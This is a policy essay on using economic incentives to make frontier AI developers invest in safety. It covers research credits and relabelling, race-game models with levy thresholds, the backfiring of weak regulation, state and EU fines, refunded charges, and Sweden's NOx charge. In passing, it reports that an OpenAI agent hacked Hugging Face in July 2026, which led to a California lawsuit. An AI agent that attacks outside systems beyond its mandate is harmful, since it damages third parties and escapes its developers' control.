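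Relabelling can be detected because Chinese accounting classes research as one kind of administrative expense. If a firm moves office costs into the research column, its other administrative expenses should fall by the same amount. They did fall sharply at each threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. In a fuller model of firms' decisions, relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research. Some of the drop might reflect firms that really moved resources into research or began counting research they had previously overlooked. Either way, most of the reported research was real, so the programme did more than encourage relabelling.

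The study also compared the notch with an ordinary credit on every unit of research. The ordinary credit does better where relabelling is difficult, but a notch can do better where relabelling is easy, because fewer firms claim it and auditors can examine each one more closely. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so auditors could examine each one closely under either design. That removes much of the notch's advantage but leaves its main drawback, the large reward for relabelling just enough to qualify.

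A tax authority can badly underestimate error and fraud in research claims, as Britain's HMRC did. It once estimated that they made up 3.6 percent of the cost of its research reliefs. After it began to audit claims at random, it raised the figure for 2020–21 to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. Nearly a third of the sampled claims involved no qualifying research, according to NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. HMRC then hired more inspectors and demanded more information with each claim. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) gives a rate of 17.6 percent for 2021–22 and 9.9 percent for 2022–23, and the accountancy firm Azets gives 6.4 percent for 2023–24. These figures include honest mistakes as well as relabelling.

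The British inspectors only had to decide whether something was research. An IRS official reviewing a safety credit would also have to decide what the research was for, and is poorly placed to judge that. Israel requires companies to get its Innovation Authority, a technical agency, to approve how they classify research expenses. An American safety credit could require similar approval, or use the outside auditors that companies are to hire under the White House accord.

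Arbel accepts that the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research is the most serious objection to these subsidies, but doubts that labs would cheat much. Arbel argues that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputation on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. This answers the worry that labs would spend the money on capabilities, but the government could still pay for nothing, because relabelling requires no elaborate scheme and saves a lab the same 20 cents however rich it is. Larger firms may be somewhat less prone to this. In Azets's figures, the rate of error and fraud was 11.1 percent in the British scheme for small and medium-sized firms and 3.2 percent in the one that larger companies mainly used.

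### Research that serves both safety and capability

Some research, such as work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, can both prevent accidents and make the model easier to sell. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so higher scores can reflect only general gains in capability.

A company can exploit this overlap without misreporting anything. Suppose a lab is considering two projects that both count as safety research. Each costs $100 million, or $72.5 million after the deduction and ordinary credit. The first would make the model more reliable and bring in $60 million in extra profit after tax. The second would study whether models deceive their overseers and bring in $30 million. Without a safety credit, the lab does neither. With a 25 percent credit, each project costs $52.8 million, so the lab does only the first. The second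 would need a credit of more than 54 percent to be profitable.

A single rate for all safety research therefore mainly adds projects that were already close to profitable, which often help the lab compete. The eight areas in the memo make this more likely, because transparency, robustness and human-AI collaboration all have obvious commercial uses. Higher rates for work with little commercial value would help, but officials would have to judge each project's commercial value.

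The memo's publication rule is a partial remedy, as in the AI Futures Project's proposal, but a lab that has to share its results may need a larger credit to do the project. The lab might also use the exception for security-sensitive findings to withhold its most valuable results.

A government could instead pay for results, for example when a certified system withstands a set of attacks. The payment would then not depend on how the lab described its spending. But paying developers for passing tests, like taxing them on measured risk, gives them reasons to tune their models to the tests.

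### Paying developers or charging them

Supporters of subsidies argue first that legislators might pass them. When Americans for Responsible Innovation began promoting its tax credit to Republicans for the 2025 budget law, Axios (2025) reported that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules and would probably find financial incentives easier to accept. Arbel made a similar argument a year later. A senator who votes for a tax credit does not have to defend a restriction on American companies.

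Events since then give this argument less support. The budget law restored the immediate deduction for all domestic research, but in February 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed no research credit specifically for AI safety. Meanwhile, regulation has become somewhat more plausible. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might soon introduce an AI safety bill. Nix (2026) found in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that pressure on Congress to act was growing that month, but that there was little agreement on what to do.

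The other main argument for credits is that a tax on American developers might help Chinese ones, whereas a credit can, in the words of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable". Faivre and Cen list leakage, in which companies move the taxed activity elsewhere, among the drawbacks of AI taxes. A credit gives companies a reason to stay. But it doesn't make up for the time a safety review takes, so even a credit that covered the review's whole direct cost might be too small to offset the lost chance of winning the race.

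Subsidies might also improve later rules. Nobody yet knows exactly what a safety law should require, and Arbel expects credit-funded research to produce tests and practices that legislators could later make compulsory. This seems plausible if labs publish the work, and it would be useful even if the credit did little to change the race.

The public cost of a safety credit depends on how much labs spend on safety research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. If labs spent $100 billion a year on capability and $2 billion on safety, a 25 percent credit on all the safety research would cost about $500 million a year, compared with almost $38 billion for the ordinary research credit. But the credit might achieve little because safety spending is so small. Even if it doubled safety research, labs would still spend 25 times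 as much on capability.

A subsidy also does not directly slow the race between labs. In Gan's model, even a fivefold rise in the labs' safety research left the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent. A tax on performance compute or measured risk gives labs some reason to slow down, and it raises money for the government instead of costing the government money.

Congress could get part of this effect by withdrawing the ordinary research credit from frontier capability research and keeping it for safety research. The credit rests on the idea that research benefits people other than the company that pays for it. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that a race to be first can instead lead companies to spend too much on research, although it finds that the benefits usually outweigh this. Without the credit, a dollar of capability research would cost 79 cents instead of 72.5. Safety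 research would become 8 percent cheaper by comparison, slightly more than under Haykel's version of the new credit, and the government would save money. But developers would see the change as a tax increase, and they would have the same reason as before to call their work safety research.

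## Charges for skipping safety steps

A tax credit works only if officials can judge what a company's research was for and how much of it the company would have done anyway. A charge for skipping a safety step is simpler to administer because officials only have to establish whether the step took place. The law names a step, such as an outside test before a model's release, and a company that omits it owes a fixed sum. Setting that sum is harder, because a company that skips a test saves time as well as the cost of the test. The cost may be small, but the time can be worth far more when companies are racing each other.

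### The race game

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model the money and the time saved by skipping precautions separately. Two developers race over many rounds. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which costs *c* and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed *s*. The developers also share product revenue of *b* each round, in proportion to their speeds. If both always play SAFE, they finish in *W* rounds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which the developers split if they finish together. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster in which it loses everything it gained.

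*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) sets *b* at 4, *c* at 1, *B* at 10,000 and *W* at 100. The table shows a developer's earnings per round at these values if skipping precautions makes it 50 percent faster and the chance of disaster is one half.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | 51 | 0.6 |
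| Developer plays UNSAFE | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Two careful developers split the prize over 100 rounds, so each gets 50 a round, plus 2 in revenue and minus 1 for precautions. An unsafe developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which is worth 150 a round, plus 2.4 in revenue, but it keeps this only half the time. Its careful rival gets only a little product revenue. As in the earlier race between companies A and B, each developer earns more by skipping precautions whatever the other does, but when both skip them, both end up worse off than if they had been careful.

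The game does not always work out this way. It has three zones, which depend on the chance of disaster:

- Below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 percent here, developers skip precautions and earn more than they would if they were all careful.
- Between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or from 33 to 78 percent, they would earn more if they were all careful, but they tend to skip precautions anyway.
- Above 78 percent, they tend to be careful, and this also earns them more.

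The boundaries depend almost entirely on the prize because it is so large here. If all developers skip safety steps, they multiply the prize per round by *s* and the chance of keeping it by 1 − *p*ᵣ. The group therefore benefits only if *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) is more than 1, which gives the lower boundary. For the upper boundary, Han and his co-authors assume that developers copy whoever is doing better and occasionally switch at random. Over time, such a population mostly settles on the choice that earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

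By this reasoning, intervention is needed only in the middle zone, which the authors call the dilemma zone, because in the other two developers already do what is best for them as a group. But this leaves out the public's losses. At a 30 percent chance of disaster, it counts as better for every developer to skip precautions, because each then earns 53.9 a round instead of 51. That gain would disappear if a disaster also caused the public a loss of as little as 15 percent of the prize. Counting the public's losses therefore makes the dilemma zone start at a lower level of risk.

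A developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move does no better at keeping the race safe. Such strategies often sustain cooperation in repeated games, because each player has future rounds to lose. Here almost everything depends on the prize at the end, and a careless rival is on course to win it. (A similar game is the basis of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).)

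### How large the levy must be

Han and colleagues did not study a government levy, but their payoffs show how large one would have to be. Suppose a developer owes *L* for every round in which it plays UNSAFE, whether or not a disaster follows. Against a careful rival, SAFE is the better choice once *L* exceeds

(1 − *p*ᵣ)[*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)] − [*B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c*]

Against an unsafe rival, *L* must exceed

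(1 − *p*ᵣ)[*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2] − [*b*/(*s* + 1) − *c*]

With the numbers in the table, the first threshold is 76.2 − 51 = 25.2 and the second is 38.5 − 0.6 = 37.9. If the levy is below 25.2, both developers pay it and keep skipping safety steps. Above 37.9, each developer takes the safety steps whatever it expects the other to do. Between the two values, all-safe and all-unsafe play are both equilibria, so a levy of 30 would be enough to keep two developers safe if they already were, but not to make two unsafe developers change.

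If developers learn by copying, as in the original game, safety becomes the more likely outcome once the levy exceeds the average of the two thresholds, about 31.6, even if it is below 37.9.

| Chance of disaster | Levy needed against a safe rival | Levy needed against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 | 45.6 |
| 50% | 25.2 | 37.9 |
| 60% | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| 70% | none | 22.5 |

The necessary levy falls as the danger rises, unlike a corrective tax, which rises with the expected harm to others. In this game, a disaster ruins the developer that caused it, so greater danger deters the developer more and a smaller levy is enough. If most of the harm fell on other people, a higher risk would do less to restrain the developer.

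If the small terms in *b* and *c* are ignored, a levy of *B*/(2*W*), or 50 a round, gives developers the right incentive in all three zones, so a regulator can set it without knowing the chance of disaster. The levy exceeds both thresholds when that chance is above 33 percent and is less than either when the chance is lower. It equals the share of the prize that a careful rival loses when a developer overtakes it, so the developer pays for what it takes from its competitor. The regulator would still need to know the value of the prize and how many rounds the race will last.

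Imperfect enforcement can greatly increase the levy needed. If inspectors catch only one skipped step in four, the levy for each one they catch must be four times as high. In the main example, a developer that would be unable to pay after a disaster expects to pay only half the time, so the thresholds double to 50.4 and 75.8.

All these levies depend on measuring payoffs per round. An unsafe developer facing a careful one finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100, and measuring this way values the time saved as if the developer could immediately start an equally valuable race. For a race that happens only once, total payoffs may be a better guide. Against a careful rival, the unsafe developer expects a total of 5,080 and would get 5,100 by being careful, so no levy is needed to make it careful. Against an unsafe rival, skipping precautions still brings in 2,567 and taking them only 40, and the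 threshold remains 37.9 a round. A levy might then matter mainly for ending a race in which all developers already expect each other to skip precautions.

### Why refunding the cost of precautions does not help

A government could instead pay for the precautions. If it refunded their full direct cost of 1, a careful developer would earn 52 against a careful rival and 1.6 against an unsafe one. A developer that skipped precautions would still earn more, 76.2 against a careful rival and 38.5 against an unsafe one, so neither developer would change its behaviour. Without the refund, a developer gains 25.2 by skipping precautions against a careful rival, and 25 of that comes from the prize.

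A payment of 38 for each safe round would work as well as a levy of 38, but it would have to be 38 times the direct cost of the precautions. If both developers were careful for 100 rounds, the government would pay 7,600, about three-quarters of the prize. A credit for safety spending has the same weakness as the refund.

Exposing developers who skip precautions has little effect for the same reason. Suppose regulators caught a developer every time it skipped a precaution, and customers then refused to buy that round's products. The developer would lose an average of 1.2 a round but still earn 75 against a careful rival. Han and his co-authors likewise found that adding a chance of this kind of detection did not change their results.

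The direct cost matters much more when the prize is far away. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) also considers a race of a million rounds, in which the prize is worth almost nothing per round and developers mainly want to earn *b*. With the other numbers unchanged and no chance of exposure, the two thresholds fall to about 0.2 and 0.4, and refunding the cost of 1 would be more than enough. A subsidy that fails in a short race for an enormous prize might therefore work in an ordinary market. In these long races, though, developers in the middle zone may take fewer risks than would be best for them as a group.

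Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied which developers compete with each other. Unsafe behaviour becomes much less common when a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few, and regulators might influence the whole population by targeting a few well-connected developers. The simulations contain 100 to 1,024 developers, so we can infer little from this result about a race among half a dozen frontier labs that all compete with one another.

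### Developers that punish or reward one another

In the 2021 study, developers reward or punish each other by changing each other's speed rather than through money. A punisher always plays SAFE. If its rival skips precautions, the punisher slows the rival down in the next round, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it, but loses some speed itself. A rewarder also plays SAFE and speeds up a careful rival, perhaps by lending staff or exchanging knowledge, and it loses some speed too.

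Han and colleagues found that harsh punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. For example, a punishment that reduces both speeds by 1.125 stops a careful developer, which normally moves at 1, and slows its unsafe rival from 1.5 to 0.375. By the paper's formula, punishers then have the advantage over unsafe developers if the chance of disaster is above 56 percent, compared with 78 percent for careful developers that do not punish. If the punishment stops both developers, punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

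Safety may not last, because careful developers who never punish do just as well as punishers while everyone is safe, and can gradually replace them. Unsafe developers then take over until punishers return. Rewarders are even less stable, since a careful developer can accept rewards without giving any. They remain rare, but they help careful developers displace unsafe ones. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards do, except where giving a reward slows the giver a lot and speeds up the recipient by considerably more.

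The effects of rewards and punishments differ more when the risk is low. If punishers can slow a rival a great deal while losing little themselves, they suppress unsafe development even where it would make all the developers better off, which the study calls over-regulation. Rewards do not have this effect. The study concludes that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may work better once the risk is clearly high.

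This is weaker evidence against a government levy than it may appear. A levy does not slow the careful developer or depend on volunteers to enforce it. By the calculation above, a levy of about 50 would not over-regulate, but a levy of 60 would. At a 30 percent chance of disaster, the levy of 60 would make both developers careful, and each would earn 51 instead of 53.9, a loss of about 5 percent. The study also leaves out harm to the public, and a regulator that counted that harm might accept such a loss to avoid a 30 percent chance of disaster.

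### Whether a weak requirement can reduce safety

In the race game, a levy that is too low is useless but harmless, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a setting in which a weak rule does harm. A general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, adapts it for its customers. Each can improve the product's safety and performance, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement, and they divide the revenue in fixed proportions. The law sets a minimum level of safety, and the penalty for missing it is severe enough that nobody sells a product below it.

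In the paper's simplest example, the two companies have the same costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, so it reaches 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4. Although the product already exceeds that minimum, the rule reduces its safety to 0.4. The general-purpose developer can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to bring the product up to 0.4. The developer loses some revenue because the product is less safe, but it saves its entire safety cost, so its profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2.

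The paper's equations imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in the example. The authors prove that some weak minimum will backfire in the model whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, this also happens when the companies negotiate their revenue shares before investing. It never happens when the rule applies only to the general-purpose developer.

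Strong requirements on both companies can do better than no regulation. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from it rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest this much, but without a rule neither could trust the other to do so.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a minimum safety level for finished products does not backfire in a similar supply chain. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The minimum either changes nothing or raises safety, and it never causes the provider to invest less.

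Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of downstream competition and bargaining. Judging by the two sets of equations, costs and the timing of payment seem to matter most.

In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of safety training costs a firm the same amount, so the firm keeps buying until it reaches its preferred level of safety. A firm that prefers a level of 100 adds 40 if the provider supplies 60, and adds the full 100 if the provider supplies nothing. A minimum of 80 therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to leave the work to its customers. But in the Laufer model, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 however much safety the developer supplies, so a minimum can force the specialist to make up for what the developer left out.

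The provider in Tsoy's model also negotiates its fees after investing in safety. If a strict rule would make customers spend more to fix an unsafe model, they will pay more for a safer one, so the provider gets some of the benefit of its investment. In the Laufer model, the developer's share of revenue is already fixed, so the specialist's extra costs do not reduce it. Backfiring therefore seems more likely where a partnership fixes revenue shares in advance than where customers can test a finished model and bargain over its price.

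Tsoy also compares ways to raise safety:

- Minimum standards, enforced by audits, raise safety or leave it unchanged, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using the model.
- Higher fines for accidents raise safety and also reduce profits.
- Subsidies for safety training raise both safety and profits, but someone has to pay for them.

Fines and subsidies change the same relative price. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, their level of safety depends on the cost of accidents divided by the cost of training, so doubling the cost of accidents has the same effect as halving the cost of training. If the risk of accidents falls in inverse proportion to training, either change raises training by 41 percent. If the provider already does all the training, a subsidy has an effect only if it goes to the provider.

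Tsoy models a much easier setting than a race to build the most powerful model. Safety lowers a firm's costs in this setting, so competition often makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, and no firm loses a prize by taking longer. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. The results may apply more to careless chatbots than to frontier labs that skip tests to release a model sooner.

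### Fines already in law

Laufer and colleagues describe how rules can backfire when they apply only to specialists. Governments have started to fine frontier developers directly, which avoids this problem. The fines resemble charges for skipping safety steps, although most of the steps concern disclosure.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. Legislators gave up some safety and liability provisions to get the law passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, while public bodies check what they report.

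New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register with the state by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the states' emphasis on transparency because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

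A fine for breaking a published framework can reward companies for promising fewer tests, unless the law also specifies the tests. A company that promises ten tests and runs eight may owe money, while a company that runs only the five it promised owes nothing.

The European Union's penalties are much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market. The Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose systemic risk.

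Enforcement is only beginning. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes this as a shift from a previously very cooperative approach. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the state AI oversight office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general created an AI enforcement unit in November. With so few inspectors, a company might reasonably expect some skipped steps to go unnoticed.

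### The fines compared with a day's revenue

These sums are small compared with a leading developer's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a company filing that put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, or about $222 million a day.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
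|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 6.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 6.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | about 20 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | about 11 days |

The EU figure assumes a full year's turnover at the October rate. Because the cap depends on the previous financial year, it lags behind current revenue when a company grows quickly. If revenue had tripled since that year, the maximum fine would equal less than four days of current revenue.

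A company that delays a release can keep selling its existing models, but it loses revenue growth. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) covers the company's third quarter, when revenue was growing by about 0.4 percent a day. If all of that growth came from new models and skipping a test brought it forward by one day, revenue would be about $0.9 million higher on every later day, and the company would recover a $1 million fine in little more than a day. Skipping a two-month review would add roughly $50 million a day, enough to cover the maximum EU fine of $2.4 billion in about seven weeks.

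These figures probably overstate the gain, because they count revenue instead of profit and some growth would happen without new models. The company also warned in its filing that growth might slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). But even a gain a hundred times smaller would cover a $1 million state fine within four months.

The race game implies much larger charges. Levies of 25.2 and 37.9 per round add up to 17 and 25 percent of the prize over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race. If the prize were worth only one year of Anthropic's revenue at the October rate, the levies on a developer that skipped precautions throughout would total $14 billion to $20 billion. To reach the lower figure under SB 53, California would have to establish nearly 14,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $1 million each. The largest EU fine would be about a sixth of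 that figure. The model's numbers are arbitrary, so this comparison can only suggest the scale, but a flat cap of $1 million per violation is unlikely to matter to a company that believes it is racing for a prize of this size.

The fines may still have some effect. A company may care more about the publicity or its customers' reaction than about the money, and a small fine can be enough to make it file a report that takes one employee a few days. The fines are least likely to make a company take a precaution that would delay a major release.

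The EU's power to restrict market access may be a stronger deterrent than its fines. Keeping an untested model off the market for two months would remove the time advantage the developer hoped to gain, at least in Europe, and regulators would not have to estimate what that advantage is worth. The developer could still use the model internally to speed up its research.

California is also trying a less predictable kind of charge, a lawsuit. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state opened a formal investigation into the incident and in September subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November it sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate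 safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). If the state wins, the judgment could make missing safeguards more expensive for every developer. But a developer deciding whether to skip a test can only guess whether anyone will sue after an incident and how much it would have to pay, whereas a levy can have a published rate.

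## Schemes that charge riskier developers and pay safer ones

A charge large enough to matter in a race may be too large for legislators to pass or for a developer to pay. A government can ease both problems by returning all the money to the developers as a group. Each developer pays a charge on its measured risk and receives a share of the total, so riskier developers in effect pay safer ones. Economists call this a refunded charge, or a feebate (a fee combined with a rebate). Eyal and Arbel's plan would also take money back from unsafe developers, but would spend it on public safety work.

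### An example with three developers

If the developers receive equal shares, each one's net payment is

net payment = *t*(*x* − *x̄*)

where *t* is the rate, *x* is the developer's measured probability of causing a disaster and *x̄* is the average for the group. Suppose the rate is $100 billion.

| Developer | Measured risk | Charge | Refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $1 billion | $3 billion | receives $2 billion |
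| B | 2% | $2 billion | $3 billion | receives $1 billion |
| C | 6% | $6 billion | $3 billion | pays $3 billion |

Net payments depend only on differences in developers' estimated risk. If the assessor overestimated everyone's risk by two percentage points, no net payment would change. This helps if experts disagree about how dangerous AI is in general but can tell which developers are more careful. However, an error that doubled every estimate would double the net payments.

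### How much of its own money a developer gets back

If C reduces its risk from 6 to 5 percent, its charge falls by $1 billion. But the pool also shrinks by $1 billion, so C's refund falls by $333 million and it saves only $667 million. In general, a developer that receives a share *h* of the pool gets back that share of anything extra it pays. Its effective rate is therefore

*t*(1 − *h*)

Fischer (2003) derives this formula for pollution taxes in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*. If developers have equal shares, the charge keeps 99 percent of its incentive effect with a hundred developers, 67 percent with three and 50 percent with two. A monopolist would have no reason to change because it would get all its money back.

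The government can correct this by raising the rate. With three developers and equal shares, a rate of $150 billion gives each developer the same incentive as an ordinary $100 billion tax. On net, A then receives $3 billion, B receives $1.5 billion and C pays $4.5 billion. The government can get the same result at the original rate by refunding each developer the average of what the other two paid.

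With equal refunds, raising the tax rate doesn't increase what the labs pay as a group, which matters when the rate has to be very high. In the earlier example from Gan's model, a tax rate of 32*W* (32 times what a lab expects to earn) cost a lab $640 billion even if it kept to the common pace. Equal refunds would require a higher rate of 48*W*, but if all three labs kept to the pace, each would owe nothing after its refund. A lab whose hazard was 0.01 above its rivals' average would owe a net $320 billion. That lab might be unable to pay, but the careful labs would no longer have to find huge sums.

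Another solution is to set the benchmark in advance. If the government announced that it would charge or pay $1 billion for each percentage point above or below 3 percent, C would save the full $1 billion by reducing its risk by one point. The government would then have to cover the shortfall.

Refunds create two further problems, which *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) describes for polluting plants. The first is that a company loses money when its rivals improve. If A taught C a technique that reduced C's risk by one point, A's refund would fall by $333 million. A might share the technique anyway, since a disaster at C could harm A too. A would gain by sharing if such a disaster would cost it more than about $33 billion, ignoring any help the technique gave C in the race.

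The second problem is that developers could collude. The group's net payment is always zero, so if all its members agree not to improve their safety, none of them pays more. An ordinary tax would still charge them for the risk. Three labs could reach such an agreement much more easily than hundreds of power plants could.

### What the refund rewards

Equal shares favor small companies. A start-up with a measured risk of 0.1 percent that joined A, B and C would pay $100 million and receive almost $2.3 billion. A minimum size for joining would keep out the smallest companies, but would give those just below it a strong reason to grow.

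A government could avoid this by returning the money in proportion to sales or computing power, but then a company could increase its refund by growing. If C makes half of all sales, it receives $4.5 billion of the $9 billion pool. If C raised its sales 10 percent while its rivals' sales and everyone's risk stayed the same, it would receive another $214 million. If its rivals grew equally fast, the refunds would stay the same, but all three companies would be larger.

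The charge is also weakened more for companies with larger shares of sales. C would get back half of any extra payment, while a company with a fifth of sales would get back a fifth. The largest company therefore has the weakest incentive to become safer, and no single increase in the rate would correct the incentives of every company.

The table compares refund rules in the earlier example of a race between two identical developers. The charge rate equals the prize, and a developer's share of performance stands in for its share of sales.

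| Use of the money | Safety compute per developer | Performance compute per developer | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.62 | 0.69 | 19.6% |
| Government keeps it | 0.91 | 0.59 | 16.1% |
| Equal refunds | 0.78 | 0.64 | 17.6% |
| Refunds by performance | 0.81 | 0.86 | 18.4% |
| Refunds by total compute | 0.99 | 0.87 | 16.9% |
| Refunds by safety compute | 1.10 | 0.71 | 15.5% |

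Equal refunds have the same effect as halving the tax, because each developer gets back half of its own payment. Doubling the rate would bring the chance of disaster down to 16.1 percent again. Refunds based on performance reduce that chance only about a third as much as an ordinary tax does, and developers buy 24 percent more performance compute than they would without a charge.

Refunds based on total compute work like a discount on all compute. Jensen and colleagues' first claim implies that such a discount helps when the safety–performance tradeoff θ is low, as it is here at 0.5. If θ is 1.5, these refunds lead to a slightly higher chance of disaster than equal refunds do (11.4 percent against 11.2 percent). A reward for growth could do more harm in Gan's model, where finishing sooner leaves less time for safety research.

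Refunds for safety compute work best because a safer developer pays a smaller charge and receives a larger refund. They work better even than a tax the government keeps. However, each extra unit of safety compute brings a refund worth 37 percent of its price, so these refunds have the same relabelling problem as a safety subsidy.

Norway uses a similar rule for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants from combustion. Companies that join an industry agreement are exempt from the state tax and instead pay into a fund, which returns the money based on what they spend on cutting emissions. The tax is 26.94 kroner per kilogram in 2026, according to the government's consultation paper *Høringsnotat avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX*.

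A refund could also depend on how much a developer reduces its risk. Amundsen and Heimvik (2024), in *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme*, compare two refund rules for emissions and recommend the one based on reductions if a government can't use a plain tax or a quota. For AI, an assessor would need a baseline for measuring the reduction, but a developer's new model may have little in common with its last one.

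### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden has charged large boilers, engines and gas turbines for nitrogen oxides since 1992 and refunded the money in proportion to the energy they produce. The rate was 40 kronor per kilogram until 2008 and has been 50 since. The charge first covered units that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year, and the government lowered this minimum to 40 in 1996 and 25 in 1997.

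The refund for 2024 was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour, according to the Swedish environmental agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). A unit that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours and emitted 0.1 kilograms of nitrogen oxides for each would pay 500,000 kronor and receive 861,000, gaining 361,000 overall. If it emitted 0.3 kilograms for each, it would lose 639,000. That year, 113 units gained money overall and 302 lost money.

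The agency's figures, including those in Naturvårdsverket's *Miljöavgift på utsläpp av kväveoxider från energiproduktion år 2016* (2017), show how emissions have changed.

| | 1992 | 1997 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per megawatt-hour (kg) | 0.409 | 0.275 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Energy produced (million megawatt-hours) | 37.5 | 54.9 | 85.5 | 65.2 |
| Total emissions (tonnes) | 15,305 | 15,107 | 16,337 | 11,453 |

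Emissions per unit of energy have fallen by 57 percent, but total emissions by only 25 percent, partly because the scheme was extended to more production units. But even between 1997 and 2010, when the size limit did not change, emissions per unit of energy fell by 31 percent while the total rose by 8 percent, because the production units generated 56 percent more energy in 2010, which had a cold winter. Progress then slowed, and emissions per unit of energy are now slightly higher than in 2015.

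The charge probably caused much of the early improvement. Sweden already had emission limits for individual plants, but after the charge began, most plants emitted far less than the limits allowed. Emissions from industrial combustion have halved since 1990, while emissions from industrial processes, which the charge does not cover, have fallen by about 18 percent. This comparison is only suggestive, since process emissions may be harder to cut.

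Continuous measurement also helped plants cut emissions. Höglund-Isaksson surveyed 114 plants and found that about a third of the reductions in the first five years cost little or nothing, because operators could use readings from their new meters to tune combustion. AI developers may find similarly cheap improvements when outsiders begin testing their systems.

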